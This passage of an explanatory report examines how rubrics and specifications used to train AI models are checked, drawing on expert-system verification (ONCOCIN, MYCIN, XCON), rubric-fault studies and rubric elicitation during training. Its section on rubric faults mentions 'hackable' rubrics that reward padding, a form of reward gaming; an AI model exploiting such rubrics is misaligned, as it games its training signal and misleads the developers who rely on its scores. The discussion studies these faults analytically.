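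Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, frontier models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often, and so did more accurate models.

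A common check is to repeat an experiment with a different judge. Chen and colleagues did this and report that their main conclusions about *GenRubric* stayed the same. That makes it unlikely that one judge's quirks produced the result, but the check is less able to rule out a mistake that all the judges share.

### When models disagree

A second model might still be useful if its disagreements pointed to errors. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested how well rubrics transfer between models, using a procedure called GER-Eval. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, wrote their own criteria for several kinds of text and used them to score examples. Each model applied its own criteria fairly consistently. Adding sample scores to the prompt usually left 70% to 90% of a model's scores unchanged.

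The researchers then gave GPT-4o's and Llama's rubrics to other models and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is roughly chance. For replies in casual conversation, agreement ranged from 0.40 to 0.81, depending on the criterion. For summaries of biomedical papers, it ranged from −0.02 to 0.19, which means the models had almost no common understanding of what "accuracy" or "coverage" meant there.

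Human-written criteria did not fix this. When the models used them to score the biomedical summaries, the correlation with people's scores was at most 0.30, and for GPT-4o-mini it was slightly negative when it was given no examples. A developer who investigated every disagreement on a technical subject would therefore mostly find noise. A consistent model is no safer, because it would apply the criterion about food the same way each time.

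Newer models and better rubrics may do much better. *GrowLoop* (2026) tested two judges from different companies on a rubric that people had started and a system had refined. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview agreed with experts on 86.0% of 200 conversational responses, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 83.6%. The system had used the same responses to develop the rubric, which probably raised both figures. Conversation was also the easier subject in GER-Eval.

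A reviewer is more likely to catch an error if it consults a source that neither model wrote, as the reviewer in *FinAutoRubric* did. A reviewer that looked up current guidelines on childhood diarrhoea would probably reject the advice to fast, even if it had learned the same outdated advice as the model that wrote the criterion. But a reviewer has little reason to check a criterion that it considers obviously correct.

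### When a wrong specification does no harm

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems, learned from millions of machine-written problems without anyone checking that each was correct. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains that AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step. Far too few problems existed in Lean to train on, so a language model translated about a million ordinary problems into about 80 million formal statements. Some translations inevitably changed the problem's meaning.

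During training, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, and Lean checked the result. Suppose the original problem is to show that $n^2+n$ is even for every positive whole number $n$, but the translation has "odd" by mistake. AlphaProof can disprove the statement by trying $n=1$, which gives 2. Lean confirms the disproof, and AlphaProof gets credit for correct mathematics. But a rubric with the same mistake, in the criterion "Concludes that $n^2+n$ is odd", would reward a false answer.

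AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest problem in the competition.

A mistranslation is harmless here because it only changes which statement the AI practises proving. Lean still checks the proof by rules that don't depend on the translator, and proving the altered statement still exercises the intended skill. At worst, the translated statement is so easy or so strange that attempting it wastes some computing time.

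The researchers still cared about accurate translations. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand to start the translator's training. The team later had it translate problems for which a correct version already existed, and used AlphaProof to prove that the two versions were equivalent. Hubert and colleagues also tested AlphaProof on problems that people had translated, because a proof of a mistranslated Olympiad problem doesn't solve the original.

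Few of the specifications in earlier sections meet these conditions. DeepSeek's tasks from real software fixes come close, but in its travel-planning tasks the same agent writes the request and the verifier. In a medical task, a mistake could be harmless if the author model also wrote the prompt. For example, if the model meant to ask about a two-year-old but wrote "five-year-old", and the rubric correctly described the care of a five-year-old, the trainee would still learn good medicine. A mistake in the criterion about food would not be harmless in this way, because the rubric is the only standard for good medicine there.

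## Which faults can be found by examining the specification itself?

A developer with tens of thousands of rubrics can't show every one to a paediatrician, but a program can go through them all. How much this helps depends on the distinction software engineers make between verification and validation. *Verification* means checking that a specification or rule set is consistent and complete in its own terms. *Validation* means checking that it gives the right results on real cases, as judged by something independent of it. Preece's *Building the Right System Right* (1998) repeats the engineer Barry Boehm's version, in which verification is "building the system right" and validation is "building the right system". For example, specialists validated MYCIN by grading its treatment advice without knowing which advice came from the program.

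The criterion that advises withholding food from a sick toddler for 24 hours would pass verification, because it is clear and contradicts nothing else in the rubric. But a developer can find some other faults without a paediatrician's expertise and remove them before training starts.

### The ONCOCIN checker

ONCOCIN was a Stanford program for treating cancer patients on experimental protocols, which set out what drugs a patient gets, when, and how to adjust the doses. In *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe describe a program that checks ONCOCIN's rules. They point out that even hundreds of test cases rarely guarantee that a knowledge base is free of errors. A new system may also be unable to run any cases until most of its rules exist, whereas the checker needs only the rules.

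The checker first groups the rules that set the same value in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one combination of drugs. For each group, it lists the conditions that the rules mention and the values those conditions can take. It then builds a table with a row for every combination of values and enters the rules that apply in each row. The table can reveal four kinds of fault:

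- *Conflict*: two rules apply in the same situation and give different results.
- *Redundancy*: two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result.
- *Subsumption*: two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so it adds nothing to the other.
- *Missing rule*: no rule applies.

In the paper's example, seven rules set the dose of the drug cytoxan within a drug combination called CVP. The rules use three conditions, each with two possible values, so there are eight possible cases. Doses are in milligrams per square metre of body surface.

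| Blood counts allow a full dose? | First cycle of chemotherapy? | First cycle since radiation? | Rules that apply | Dose or fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 80 | 250 |
| no | yes | yes | 667 and 67 | Redundancy: both reduce 250 to suit the blood counts |
| yes | yes | no | 76 | Previous dose plus 50 |
| no | yes | no | none | Missing rule |
| yes | no | yes | 82 | 250 or the previous dose, whichever is lower |
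| no | no | yes | 600 and 69 | Conflict |
| yes | no | no | 76 | Previous dose plus 50 |
| no | no | no | none | Missing rule |

Rule 76 is a default, which ONCOCIN uses only if no ordinary rule applies. It therefore doesn't conflict with rules 80 and 82, although its conditions also hold in their rows.

Rule 600 sets the dose at 250 or the previous dose, whichever is lower, while rule 69 reduces that amount because of the patient's blood counts. This conflict is serious because ONCOCIN stops at the first rule that succeeds, so a patient with poor blood counts would get the full or the reduced dose depending on which rule it tried first.

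The two missing rules concern patients who need a lower dose but haven't just had radiation, which doesn't sound rare. Someone had just added one rule and deleted another, and the checker was run to see whether these changes had caused errors. For each gap, the checker can write out the missing rule in English with a blank for the dose, which an expert has to fill in.

An expert also has to decide which of the reported faults are real, because only a conflict is certain to be an error. Redundant rules do no harm in ONCOCIN until someone edits one and forgets the other. They are worse in a system that adds up scores, such as MYCIN with its certainty factors, because the same evidence counts twice. A rubric adds up scores too, so two criteria that reward the same thing double its weight. Some missing combinations are not faults because they are impossible, such as a pregnant man or an alcoholic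 infant.

Suwa and colleagues ran the checker repeatedly while they built ONCOCIN. It suggested rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked, and it found conflicts and redundancies, mostly caused by rules given the wrong context. One meaningless combination led the team to realise that several yes-or-no conditions were values of a single condition. The researchers don't report how many faults of each kind they found, or how many the checker missed.

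### Faults that involve several rules

*Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1985) describes CHECK, a program from the aerospace company Lockheed that also looks for circular chains, in which a conclusion depends on itself, and for conditions that nothing can satisfy and conclusions that nothing uses. A typing error can cause the last of these. If a rule concludes that someone is a "profesor", no rule about professors will apply to that person. CHECK's test for missing rules is narrower than ONCOCIN's. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (1987) makes clearer that CHECK looks for possible values that no rule mentions, not for every missing combination. For instance, a set of rules might give a price for small and large items but none for medium ones.

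To find conflicts and redundancies, CHECK compares every rule with every other, which takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons for $n$ rules. With 500 rules, that is 124,750 comparisons, which is easy for a program but impractical by hand. But comparing two rules at a time misses faults that arise through a chain of rules. For example, if A implies B, B implies C, and A implies "not C", no two of these rules conflict, but the three together produce a contradiction whenever A is true. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) reviews several later tools that trace whole chains to catch such faults.

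Missing rules are harder to search for because the number of combinations of conditions grows quickly. One knowledge base in the review had 144 rules and 49 conditions, each with three possible values. A complete table would need $3^{49}$ rows, or about $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. COVER, the reviewers' own tool, examined only about 11,000 combinations. It starts with the smallest ones and considers only conditions that existing rules connect. This makes the search practical, but COVER may not detect a missing rule that combines two conditions if no existing rule connects them.

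### What the checkers found in working systems

Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* (1994), ran COVER on five expert systems whose developers considered them finished. The developers had tested all five and delivered them to their users, and three were in regular use. Preece's 1998 paper gives the number of anomalies for four of the systems:

| System | Size (rules or similar items) | Redundancy | Conflict | Circular chains | Missing rules or unused inputs |
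|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, faults in an astronaut's jetpack | 170 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adhesive-tape maker, choice of product | 230 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| UK Health Service, care planning | 405 | 5 | 40 | 4 | 17 |
| Bell Canada, equipment faults | 1,060 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

One of NASA's rules was meant to report a failure when the jetpack's automatic stabiliser didn't correct a roll. It mistakenly required the stabiliser to be off, which its other conditions ruled out, so it could never apply. Ordinary testing would have revealed this only if someone had tried that particular failure. In the UK system, a homeless patient would not be going home under one rule, but under another the question was irrelevant for such a patient.

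An anomaly is only a symptom of a probable error, and Preece and Shinghal found three kinds that were often harmless. Some systems had both a specific rule and a more general one, and always tried the specific one first. Some loops were deliberate, and some "missing" rules were for situations in which the program was supposed to do nothing. For example, COVER reported that Bell Canada's system had no rule for when someone had replaced a fuse that hadn't blown. The table above lists no missing rules for that system, so its counts may exclude some false alarms.

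The counts also depend on the tool. Lockheed's *Validation of Knowledge Based Systems* (1991) reports that a different checker, run on the NASA system, found 4 redundant rules, 9 facts or conclusions that the program could never reach, and many rules that could never apply.

Finding errors in finished systems shows that a checker is useful, but not how much it misses. To measure that, researchers planted faults and counted how many each method found. *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* (Preece, 2001) reviews three such studies.

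In one study, a simple checker found between 19% and 38% of the faults in a 41-rule system, depending on the stage of development at which the researchers introduced them. Test cases based on what the system was supposed to do found between 62% and 92%. The comparison favours testing, because the system was small enough to test exhaustively and the checker could only compare rules in pairs.

In another study, developers and experts who used a better checker on two nuclear-power systems found almost twice as many faults as people who only read the rules. They also took less time and raised half as many false alarms, but found only 59% of the faults.

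The remaining study used three tools on three faulty versions of a 207-rule system. One checked for redundancy and conflict, one checked for missing rules, and one generated test cases. Together they found at least 61% of the faults in each version, and fewer than 29% of the faults they found were found by more than one tool. The tools overlapped much less than the AI judges in the previous section, probably because they worked in different ways. Three versions of one system is a small sample, but the result suggests that a developer may gain more from adding a different kind of check than from adding another judge.

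### The same table for a rubric

Suppose an author model writes one rubric for all parents' questions about vomiting and diarrhoea, and two of its criteria concern where to treat the child:

- If the child shows signs of dehydration, the answer tells the parent to get urgent medical care.
- If the child is at least one year old, the answer tells the parent to care for the child at home.

Each criterion sounds sensible, and an author model could easily write both. With two yes-or-no conditions, the table has four rows:

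| Signs of dehydration? | At least one year old? | What the rubric rewards |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | Clash: urgent care and care at home |
| yes | no | Urgent care |
| no | yes | Care at home |
| no | no | Gap: nothing |

The clash affects a dehydrated three-year-old. If the criteria have equal weight, an answer that sends the child to hospital gets the same score as one that keeps the child at home. An answer that gives both instructions can get full marks, so training would push the trainee to contradict itself. The gap affects a baby with no signs of dehydration, for whom the reward doesn't depend on where the answer recommends treatment. The table reveals both faults, but a doctor still has to decide what the rubric should say.

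The hotel-price rules in DeepSeek's travel-planning task have the same two faults.

This method is harder to apply to a rubric than to ONCOCIN, where every rule had a fixed format that a program could interpret. A language model would have to turn ordinary sentences into conditions, and it might treat "infant" and "under one year old" as different conditions. The table is also less useful when a rubric covers a single prompt, because the prompt usually specifies the child's age and symptoms, leaving only one row. It is more useful for general principles, reward code and any rubric that serves many prompts.

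The main limit is that the table contains only conditions somebody has already named. The two criteria don't mention blood in the diarrhoea, which may call for a doctor even if the child isn't dehydrated. The table has no column for blood, so a checker would report that the "no, yes" row is fine. If someone adds a criterion that sends children with bloody diarrhoea to a doctor, the table grows to eight rows and a checker can find the new clash with the advice to stay at home.

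In *Expert system verification and validation*, O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993) also argue that completeness checks can find some places where an expert system is probably missing knowledge, but can't establish that it is all there. A complete table of MYCIN's rules would still have had no column for the fluid that a cholera patient loses. Similarly, a table of the conditions in the AI-written rubrics that didn't include refusing a harmful request might have no gaps.

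### What experts found wrong with 85 rubrics

Most AI-written rubrics are lists of loosely worded criteria, so many of their faults have no counterpart in ONCOCIN. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) lists these faults, drawing on 85 rubrics from five collections. People wrote two of the collections, and automatic methods produced the other three, including *OpenRubrics*. Three experts examined each rubric. They first wrote free-form criticisms, from which GPT-5.2 proposed a list of faults. The experts then applied the list to more rubrics and revised it, stopping after four rounds, when they found nothing new to add. Two experts agreed 87% of the time on whether a rubric had a particular fault.

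The final list has eight faults:

| Fault | What is wrong | Human-written rubrics | AI-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Uses words such as "clear" without saying what counts | 53% | 87% |
| Non-atomic | Puts several requirements into one criterion | 26% | 60% |
| Ungrounded | Requires a fact to be right without giving the fact or a way to check it | 42% | 47% |
| Misaligned or rigid | Grades the wrong thing, or is needlessly strict | 63% | 20% |
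| Missing criteria | Has no criterion for something the prompt requires | 47% | 37% |
| Redundant | Scores the same requirement more than once | 26% | 23% |
| Low signal | Gives similar scores to good and bad answers | 21% | 40% |
| Hackable | Gives high scores for padding | 0% | 13% |

Human-written rubrics were mostly too strict, and AI-written rubrics were mostly too vague. In an extreme example from the paper, a misaligned rubric requires a haiku about winter to include five academic citations.

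The percentages fit groups of 19 human-written and 30 AI-written rubrics, which are small enough that some of the differences may be due to chance. Four of the AI-written rubrics would be hackable and none of the human-written ones, but if four hackable rubrics were distributed at random among all 49, all four would be in the AI-written group about 13% of the time. The difference in misaligned or rigid rubrics, roughly 12 of the 19 human-written ones against 6 of the 30 AI-written ones, is harder to attribute to chance. However, the two collections also cover different tasks, with detailed research reports among the human-written rubrics and creative writing among the AI-written ones, so who wrote the rubrics may not be the only cause.

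AI-written rubrics look surprisingly good on missing criteria, given how few of the human criteria such rubrics contained in *RubricBench*. The two results are compatible because *RIFT* records only whether a rubric misses at least one requirement, not how many. Its experts were also told to label a criterion subjective, not missing, if it mentions a requirement vaguely. A rubric that asks for "appropriate safety advice" would therefore count as covering the signs of dehydration. Most of the AI-written rubrics had this kind of vagueness, which *RubricBench* would often have counted as a failure to match a human criterion.

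Conflict isn't on the list, even though it was the only fault Suwa and colleagues considered certain to be an error. The instructions do mention a "self-contradictory" label, which suggests the experts once used one and later dropped it or merged it with another.

The labels are also fairly weak predictors of whether a rubric works. On two of the AI-written collections, Qi and colleagues checked whether a judge using the rubric preferred the same answer as people did. Rubrics that led to the wrong choice averaged 3.66 fault labels, and the others averaged 3.15. The correlation was only 0.16, so a judge using a rubric with several of these faults will often still pick the right answer.

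### Can a model find these faults?

Qi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for the eight faults in 50 expert-labelled rubrics. They also tried three indirect signals, such as how often judges disagree when using the same rubric. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of real faults a method finds with the share of its reports that are correct.

A program can get a high F1 on a common fault by reporting it in every rubric. If a share $p$ of rubrics has the fault, the program's F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. The last column gives this score as a baseline, assuming that the faults were as common in the test as in the table above.

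| Fault | GPT-5.2 | Best indirect signal | Reporting every rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Misaligned or rigid | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Missing criteria | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Low signal | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Non-atomic | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Redundant | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Ungrounded | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Hackable | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The highest score, 0.86 for subjective wording, is therefore one of the least impressive. GPT-5.2 was most useful for finding redundant, misaligned and low-signal rubrics, and somewhat useful for finding missing criteria. For ungrounded rubrics, it did worse than reporting every rubric as ungrounded. The indirect signals' scores are slightly inflated because the researchers chose each signal's cut-off to maximize its score on these same rubrics.

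GPT-5.2 didn't correctly identify any hackable rubrics, though there were probably only about four. Hackability is the fault that matters most in training, and it may be hard to detect by reading the rubric. To see that a rubric is hackable, a model has to imagine a bad answer that would score well. The experiments with *RubricArmor* suggest that writing out such an answer in full helps, since describing possible defects improved the rubrics much less.

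*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which applies the same list to medical benchmarks, separates faults in a single criterion from faults in the rubric as a whole. A checker can find subjective, non-atomic and ungrounded criteria by reading one line at a time, but has to read the whole rubric to find redundancy, low signal, hackability and missing criteria. To find missing criteria, it also has to know what the prompt requires. A checker that takes the request at face value, as many author models did in *RubricBench*, would approve a rubric that also takes it at face value.

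### Searching for contradictions in a model's principles

A general document such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude applies to too many possible situations to list in a table. Researchers can instead generate situations in which its principles might conflict and see what models do. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports one such test, in which twelve frontier models responded to more than 300,000 scenarios that each forced a choice between two values.

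The search found principles that contradict each other, passages that models interpret differently, and guidance too general to distinguish a good response from a poor one. In scenarios where the models disagreed strongly, they violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often as elsewhere. Disagreement is therefore an easy way to pick out the scenarios a person should read.

Part of that relationship is automatic, because if a specification allows only one of two responses and two models respond differently, at least one of them must violate it. Models from different companies also learn from different specifications, so they may disagree even where a given specification is clear. But *Mind the Gap* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that failures of this kind also appeared among models trained on the same specification, and differences between companies can't explain those failures.

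*Mind the Gap* also points out that if nobody resolves a contradiction between principles, whoever ranks the responses has to choose between them, and so gains considerable discretion over what the model learns. When an author model turns general principles into rubrics, it makes that choice, perhaps differently from one prompt to the next, and the developers may never find out that there was a choice to make.

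*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a routine for fixing such problems in documents that define how to classify conversations. A person points out a mistake, such as professional criticism flagged as abuse. An AI system revises the relevant passage and checks it for conflicts with the rest of the document and related documents, much as ONCOCIN's builders reran their checker after changing a rule. Models from several companies then classify real conversations. If they disagree, the system traces the disagreement to a passage and drafts a correction, which a person reviews.

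As in Davis's work with MYCIN, each correction in this routine starts from a particular case. The routine can also reveal a condition that nobody had named, if a real conversation happens to involve one and the models respond to it differently. The paper uses models from different companies because models from the same family share biases, so their agreement doesn't show that a passage is clear. But in Hossain and colleagues' tests, errors were about as strongly correlated between companies as within one family of models. If every model has learned that a toddler with a stomach illness should go without food for a day, they will all approve that advice, and there will be no disagreement to trace.

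## How was elicited knowledge tested and kept correct, and would the same work now?

Only someone who knows current paediatrics is likely to catch the bad advice about withholding food from a sick toddler. Builders of expert systems also relied on specialists to check their programs. This was harder than the builders expected, because the specialists disagreed with one another and didn't judge a program as they would judge a colleague. Rules that passed could also go out of date, as the advice about food did, so somebody had to keep correcting them without breaking the ones that worked.

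### Two evaluations that couldn't be interpreted

By 1973 the MYCIN group had run about a hundred cases of bacterial blood infection through the program, revising the rules whenever it found a problem. The doctors on the project were impressed, but the group wanted better evidence than their praise. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the MYCIN book, describes the group's first two attempts to get it.

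Shortliffe gave five doctors from Stanford's infectious-disease division printouts of MYCIN's questions and advice for 15 cases. They approved of just under 75% of the advice. In the mid-1970s, the group asked ten specialists, half of them from outside Stanford, to judge MYCIN's advice using patients' charts. The rules had improved considerably by then, but approval was again about 75%.

This was disappointing, because the group wanted a majority of experts to approve the advice in at least 90% of cases before any doctor used the program on patients. But the evaluators knew they were judging a computer, and some seemed to object to that more than to its advice. One wrote that the computer couldn't tell how sick the patient was, and that a doctor would have to see the patient to judge. The group also hadn't measured how human specialists would score on the same test. If specialists approved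 of only 75% of one another's prescriptions, it would be unreasonable to expect a program to do better.

The studies were also slow. Some evaluators in the second study took more than a year to return their forms, although the group paid them a small fee.

### The blinded evaluation

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) dealt with both flaws. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis, including at least one each of the bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous kinds. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment the patients had received served as a tenth set of prescriptions.

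Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on treating meningitis, then rated the 100 prescriptions. The researchers put the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and didn't tell the evaluators that one prescriber was a program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the evaluator considered it equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable cause |
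|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment the patients received | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, on ten cases. A safer conclusion is that it chose drugs for meningitis about as well as Stanford's specialists did. The student's low score shows that the test could distinguish good prescribing from bad.

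The hospital's own doctors matched MYCIN in the last two columns, but they did it by prescribing more drugs. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

In the three cases that MYCIN lost, it had prescribed penicillin alone, which would have worked against the organism each time. In two of the cases, most evaluators preferred a combination of drugs. In the third, four evaluators prescribed penicillin alone and four wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, so neither treatment had a majority.

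### When the experts disagree

The MYCIN group counted the program's advice as correct if it agreed with the experts, even if they all turned out to be wrong. *The Problem of Evaluation* explains why it would have been unfair to judge the advice by what happened to the patients. The laboratory might later find a rare bacterium that no good doctor would have expected. Some patients die despite the best available treatment, and some recover despite the wrong drug.

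Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, later measured how much the eight evaluators had agreed. On average, any two evaluators gave the same verdict on a prescription 59.1% of the time. They accepted slightly more than half of the prescriptions, so chance would have produced agreement about 50% of the time. On 53 of the 100 prescriptions, fewer than six of the eight evaluators agreed. The disagreement wasn't concentrated in a few cases, and differences in how strict the evaluators were didn't explain it.

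Evaluators also sometimes contradicted themselves. On 22 occasions, an evaluator gave different ratings to identical treatments for the same patient, and on 15, an evaluator rejected a treatment identical to their own. Differences in dose, which evaluators were supposed to ignore, may have caused some of these contradictions.

Letsinger also scored the evaluators' own prescriptions using the other evaluators' votes. Their average approval was 69.9%, and even this may be too high, because evaluators could have looked at the other prescriptions before settling on their own. Probably no doctor could have met the original target of 90%.

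Comparisons between AI-written and expert rubrics need the same kind of baseline. Suppose an AI's rubric contains half of a physician's criteria. If a second physician's rubric would contain 90% of the first physician's criteria, the AI has done badly, but if it would contain 55%, the AI has done about as well as a colleague. *RubricBench* kept only the criteria that its annotators agreed on, which makes the reference cleaner but removes the disagreement needed to set the baseline.

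Disagreement also matters in training, because a rubric reduces a contested question to a yes or a no. One of the meningitis specialists might write a rubric that rewards penicillin alone, an answer that another specialist's rubric might penalise. The trainee would learn the rubric author's view and could not tell from its score that experts were divided.

The MYCIN group found that disagreement over the exact certainty factors in the rules mattered little. Clancey and Cooper varied these numbers over a wide range, and MYCIN's decisions on the meningitis cases hardly changed. The content of the rules mattered much more. A developer can run the same test on a rubric by changing its weights and checking whether the ranking of a set of answers changes. If the ranking barely changes, experts can spend their time on the criteria rather than the weights.

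### Half the rules changed every year

XCON, an expert system at the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation, shows that rules can still need a lot of work after they pass their tests. Digital's customers chose from a wide range of components, and some orders included incompatible parts or left out essential ones. XCON corrected the orders and worked out where each part should go in the cabinets.

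John McDermott and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University delivered XCON to Digital in 1980, with about 750 rules. According to *R1 And Beyond*, a 1984 account by Polit, a member of Digital's AI staff, the company found that it couldn't simply run the program as it was. It set up a maintenance group, but most members were engineers with no expertise in AI, and none knew the programming language. They needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could take over. The program had about 1,000 rules by then, and 2,500 when Polit wrote.

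Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. The article doesn't give a figure, but Digital's training programme gives some idea of the cost. Future maintainers took a 14-week course and then spent nine months as apprentices.

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year, which is around 60 a week. The program was also becoming harder to change, and the paper examines whether a new version would be easier to maintain.

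Better interviews with experts wouldn't have prevented all this work, because Digital kept introducing new options, and a rule could be right one year and wrong the next. Medical rubrics also go out of date, though more slowly. A developer who reuses old rubrics is relying on medical knowledge at least as old as the rubrics.

Changing a rule can also make the program do worse on cases it used to handle well. *The Problem of Evaluation* recommends keeping a library of old cases and rerunning all of them after each change.

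### Adding an exception instead of editing a rule

Compton and Jansen maintained GARVAN-ES1, a thyroid program. Whenever it misinterpreted a patient's results, its builders added the case to a database and refined the rules. They used these stored examples, which they called *cornerstone cases*, to test later changes. Special tools showed which rules each case had triggered and suggested edits.

Compton and Jansen then developed a method called ripple-down rules. When a rule is faulty, the expert leaves it unchanged and adds an exception, which the program considers only when that rule applies.

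Take an invented example. The body releases more of a hormone called TSH when the thyroid gland isn't producing enough, so the first rule reports an underactive thyroid if TSH is high. An expert wrote this rule for patient A, whose case the program has stored. Patient B then arrives with a high TSH, and the program gives the same report. But patient B already takes thyroxine, which replaces the missing hormone, so the useful report would be that the dose may be too low. The program shows the expert the two patients side by side:

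| | Patient A (stored) | Patient B (new) |
|---|---|---|
| TSH | high | high |
| Feels tired | yes | yes |
| Takes thyroxine | no | yes |
| Correct report | Underactive thyroid | Thyroxine dose may be too low |

Suppose the expert's first suggestion is to make an exception for patients who feel tired. The program rejects this, because patient A is tired too and would now get the wrong report. The expert then chooses thyroxine, and the rule becomes:

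- If TSH is high, report an underactive thyroid,
  - except if the patient takes thyroxine, in which case report that the dose may be too low.

Patient A doesn't take thyroxine, so the old report still applies. The program accepts the exception and stores patient B with it. If patient C started taking thyroxine only two weeks ago, it's too early to judge the dose, so the expert adds an exception to the exception. The program checks the new exception against patient B.

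The expert only has to state a difference between two patients, not a rule that holds for everyone. This fits Compton and Jansen's view that experts are better at justifying particular judgements than at stating general rules. But the check covers only the stored cases, so the exception might still be wrong for the next patient. The expert may also have to enter the same knowledge several times, because an exception to one rule has no effect on the others.

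A developer could maintain rubrics in much the same way, by storing answers with an expert's verdict on each. Suppose a rubric for stomach illness rewards advice to care for the child at home, and a doctor objects when the child has blood in the diarrhoea. The developer would add this exception, then rerun the judge on the stored answers about children without this symptom to check that its verdicts still match the expert's. Language models make the rerunning easy. *RubricArmor* checks its repairs in a similar way, but relies on a model's verdicts instead of a doctor's.

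### What 262 physicians could write

The closest modern equivalent to MYCIN's panel is the 262 physicians, with experience in 60 countries, whom OpenAI recruited to build HealthBench in 2025. They wrote a rubric for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. OpenAI also had 34 general criteria, such as whether an answer to an emergency sends the user to urgent care, and applied one to a conversation only if most of the physicians consulted agreed that it belonged there. The criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations didn't go through this vote.

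Physicians also graded answers on the general criteria, so OpenAI could compare its AI judge with them. The judge agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. MYCIN's first two evaluations lacked this human baseline.

The physicians wrote about 180 criteria each. At that rate, writing the medical part of *RubricHub* by hand would take about 5,000 physicians. Few developers could organise that many for one subject, so physicians' rubrics are more practical for testing the results of training than as the main training material.

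### Revising the rubric during training

If experts can write only a limited number of rubrics, an AI might add more as the trainee's mistakes appear. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) tested one such method, OnlineRubrics, using it to supplement human-written rubrics.

At each step, the current trainee and a comparison model each answer a prompt eight times. The comparison model is either the trainee before any of this training or the trainee just before the latest update. Another model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the system adds about eight new criteria to the human-written rubric and scores the answers.

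The paper also gives a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Let $g_U$ be the direction in which training would push the trainee if the rubric were complete, and $g_R$ the direction in which the existing rubric pushes it. Then

$$\|g_U - g_R\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\|^2}\;\cdot\;\|w_I\|_1$$

The square root measures how strongly the probabilities of the trainee's answers depend on its parameters, and $\|w_I\|_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria. If the missing criteria have a total weight of 10 and the system finds some that account for 4, the largest possible error falls by 40%. But this assumes the new criteria are correct. A wrong one adds its own error, which the formula doesn't cover.

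Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,500 general prompts and, separately, on 1,864 science and mathematics prompts. The first and third results columns show scores on human-written rubrics for other prompts. AlpacaEval is a general test in which a model compares answers.

| Rubric used in training | General rubrics | AlpacaEval wins (corrected for length) | Science and mathematics rubrics | GPQA-Diamond |
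|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.4 | 30.0% (28.2%) | 33.6 | 34.7% |
| AI-written | 58.8 | 39.5% (28.2%) | 37.1 | 36.6% |
| Human-written | 61.0 | 46.4% (28.0%) | 39.2 | 36.2% |
| Human-written, plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1% (29.4%) | 40.9 | 33.6% |
| Human-written, plus criteria from comparisons with the previous version | 63.2 | 55.0% (30.4%) | 41.5 | 38.1% |

The added criteria raised the rubric scores by a little over two points compared with human-written rubrics alone. On AlpacaEval, the gain was 8.6 points before correcting for length and 2.4 points after. Human-written rubrics alone raised the uncorrected win rate from 30.0% to 46.4% but didn't improve the corrected one. The 1.9-point gain on GPQA-Diamond amounts to about four of its 198 questions.

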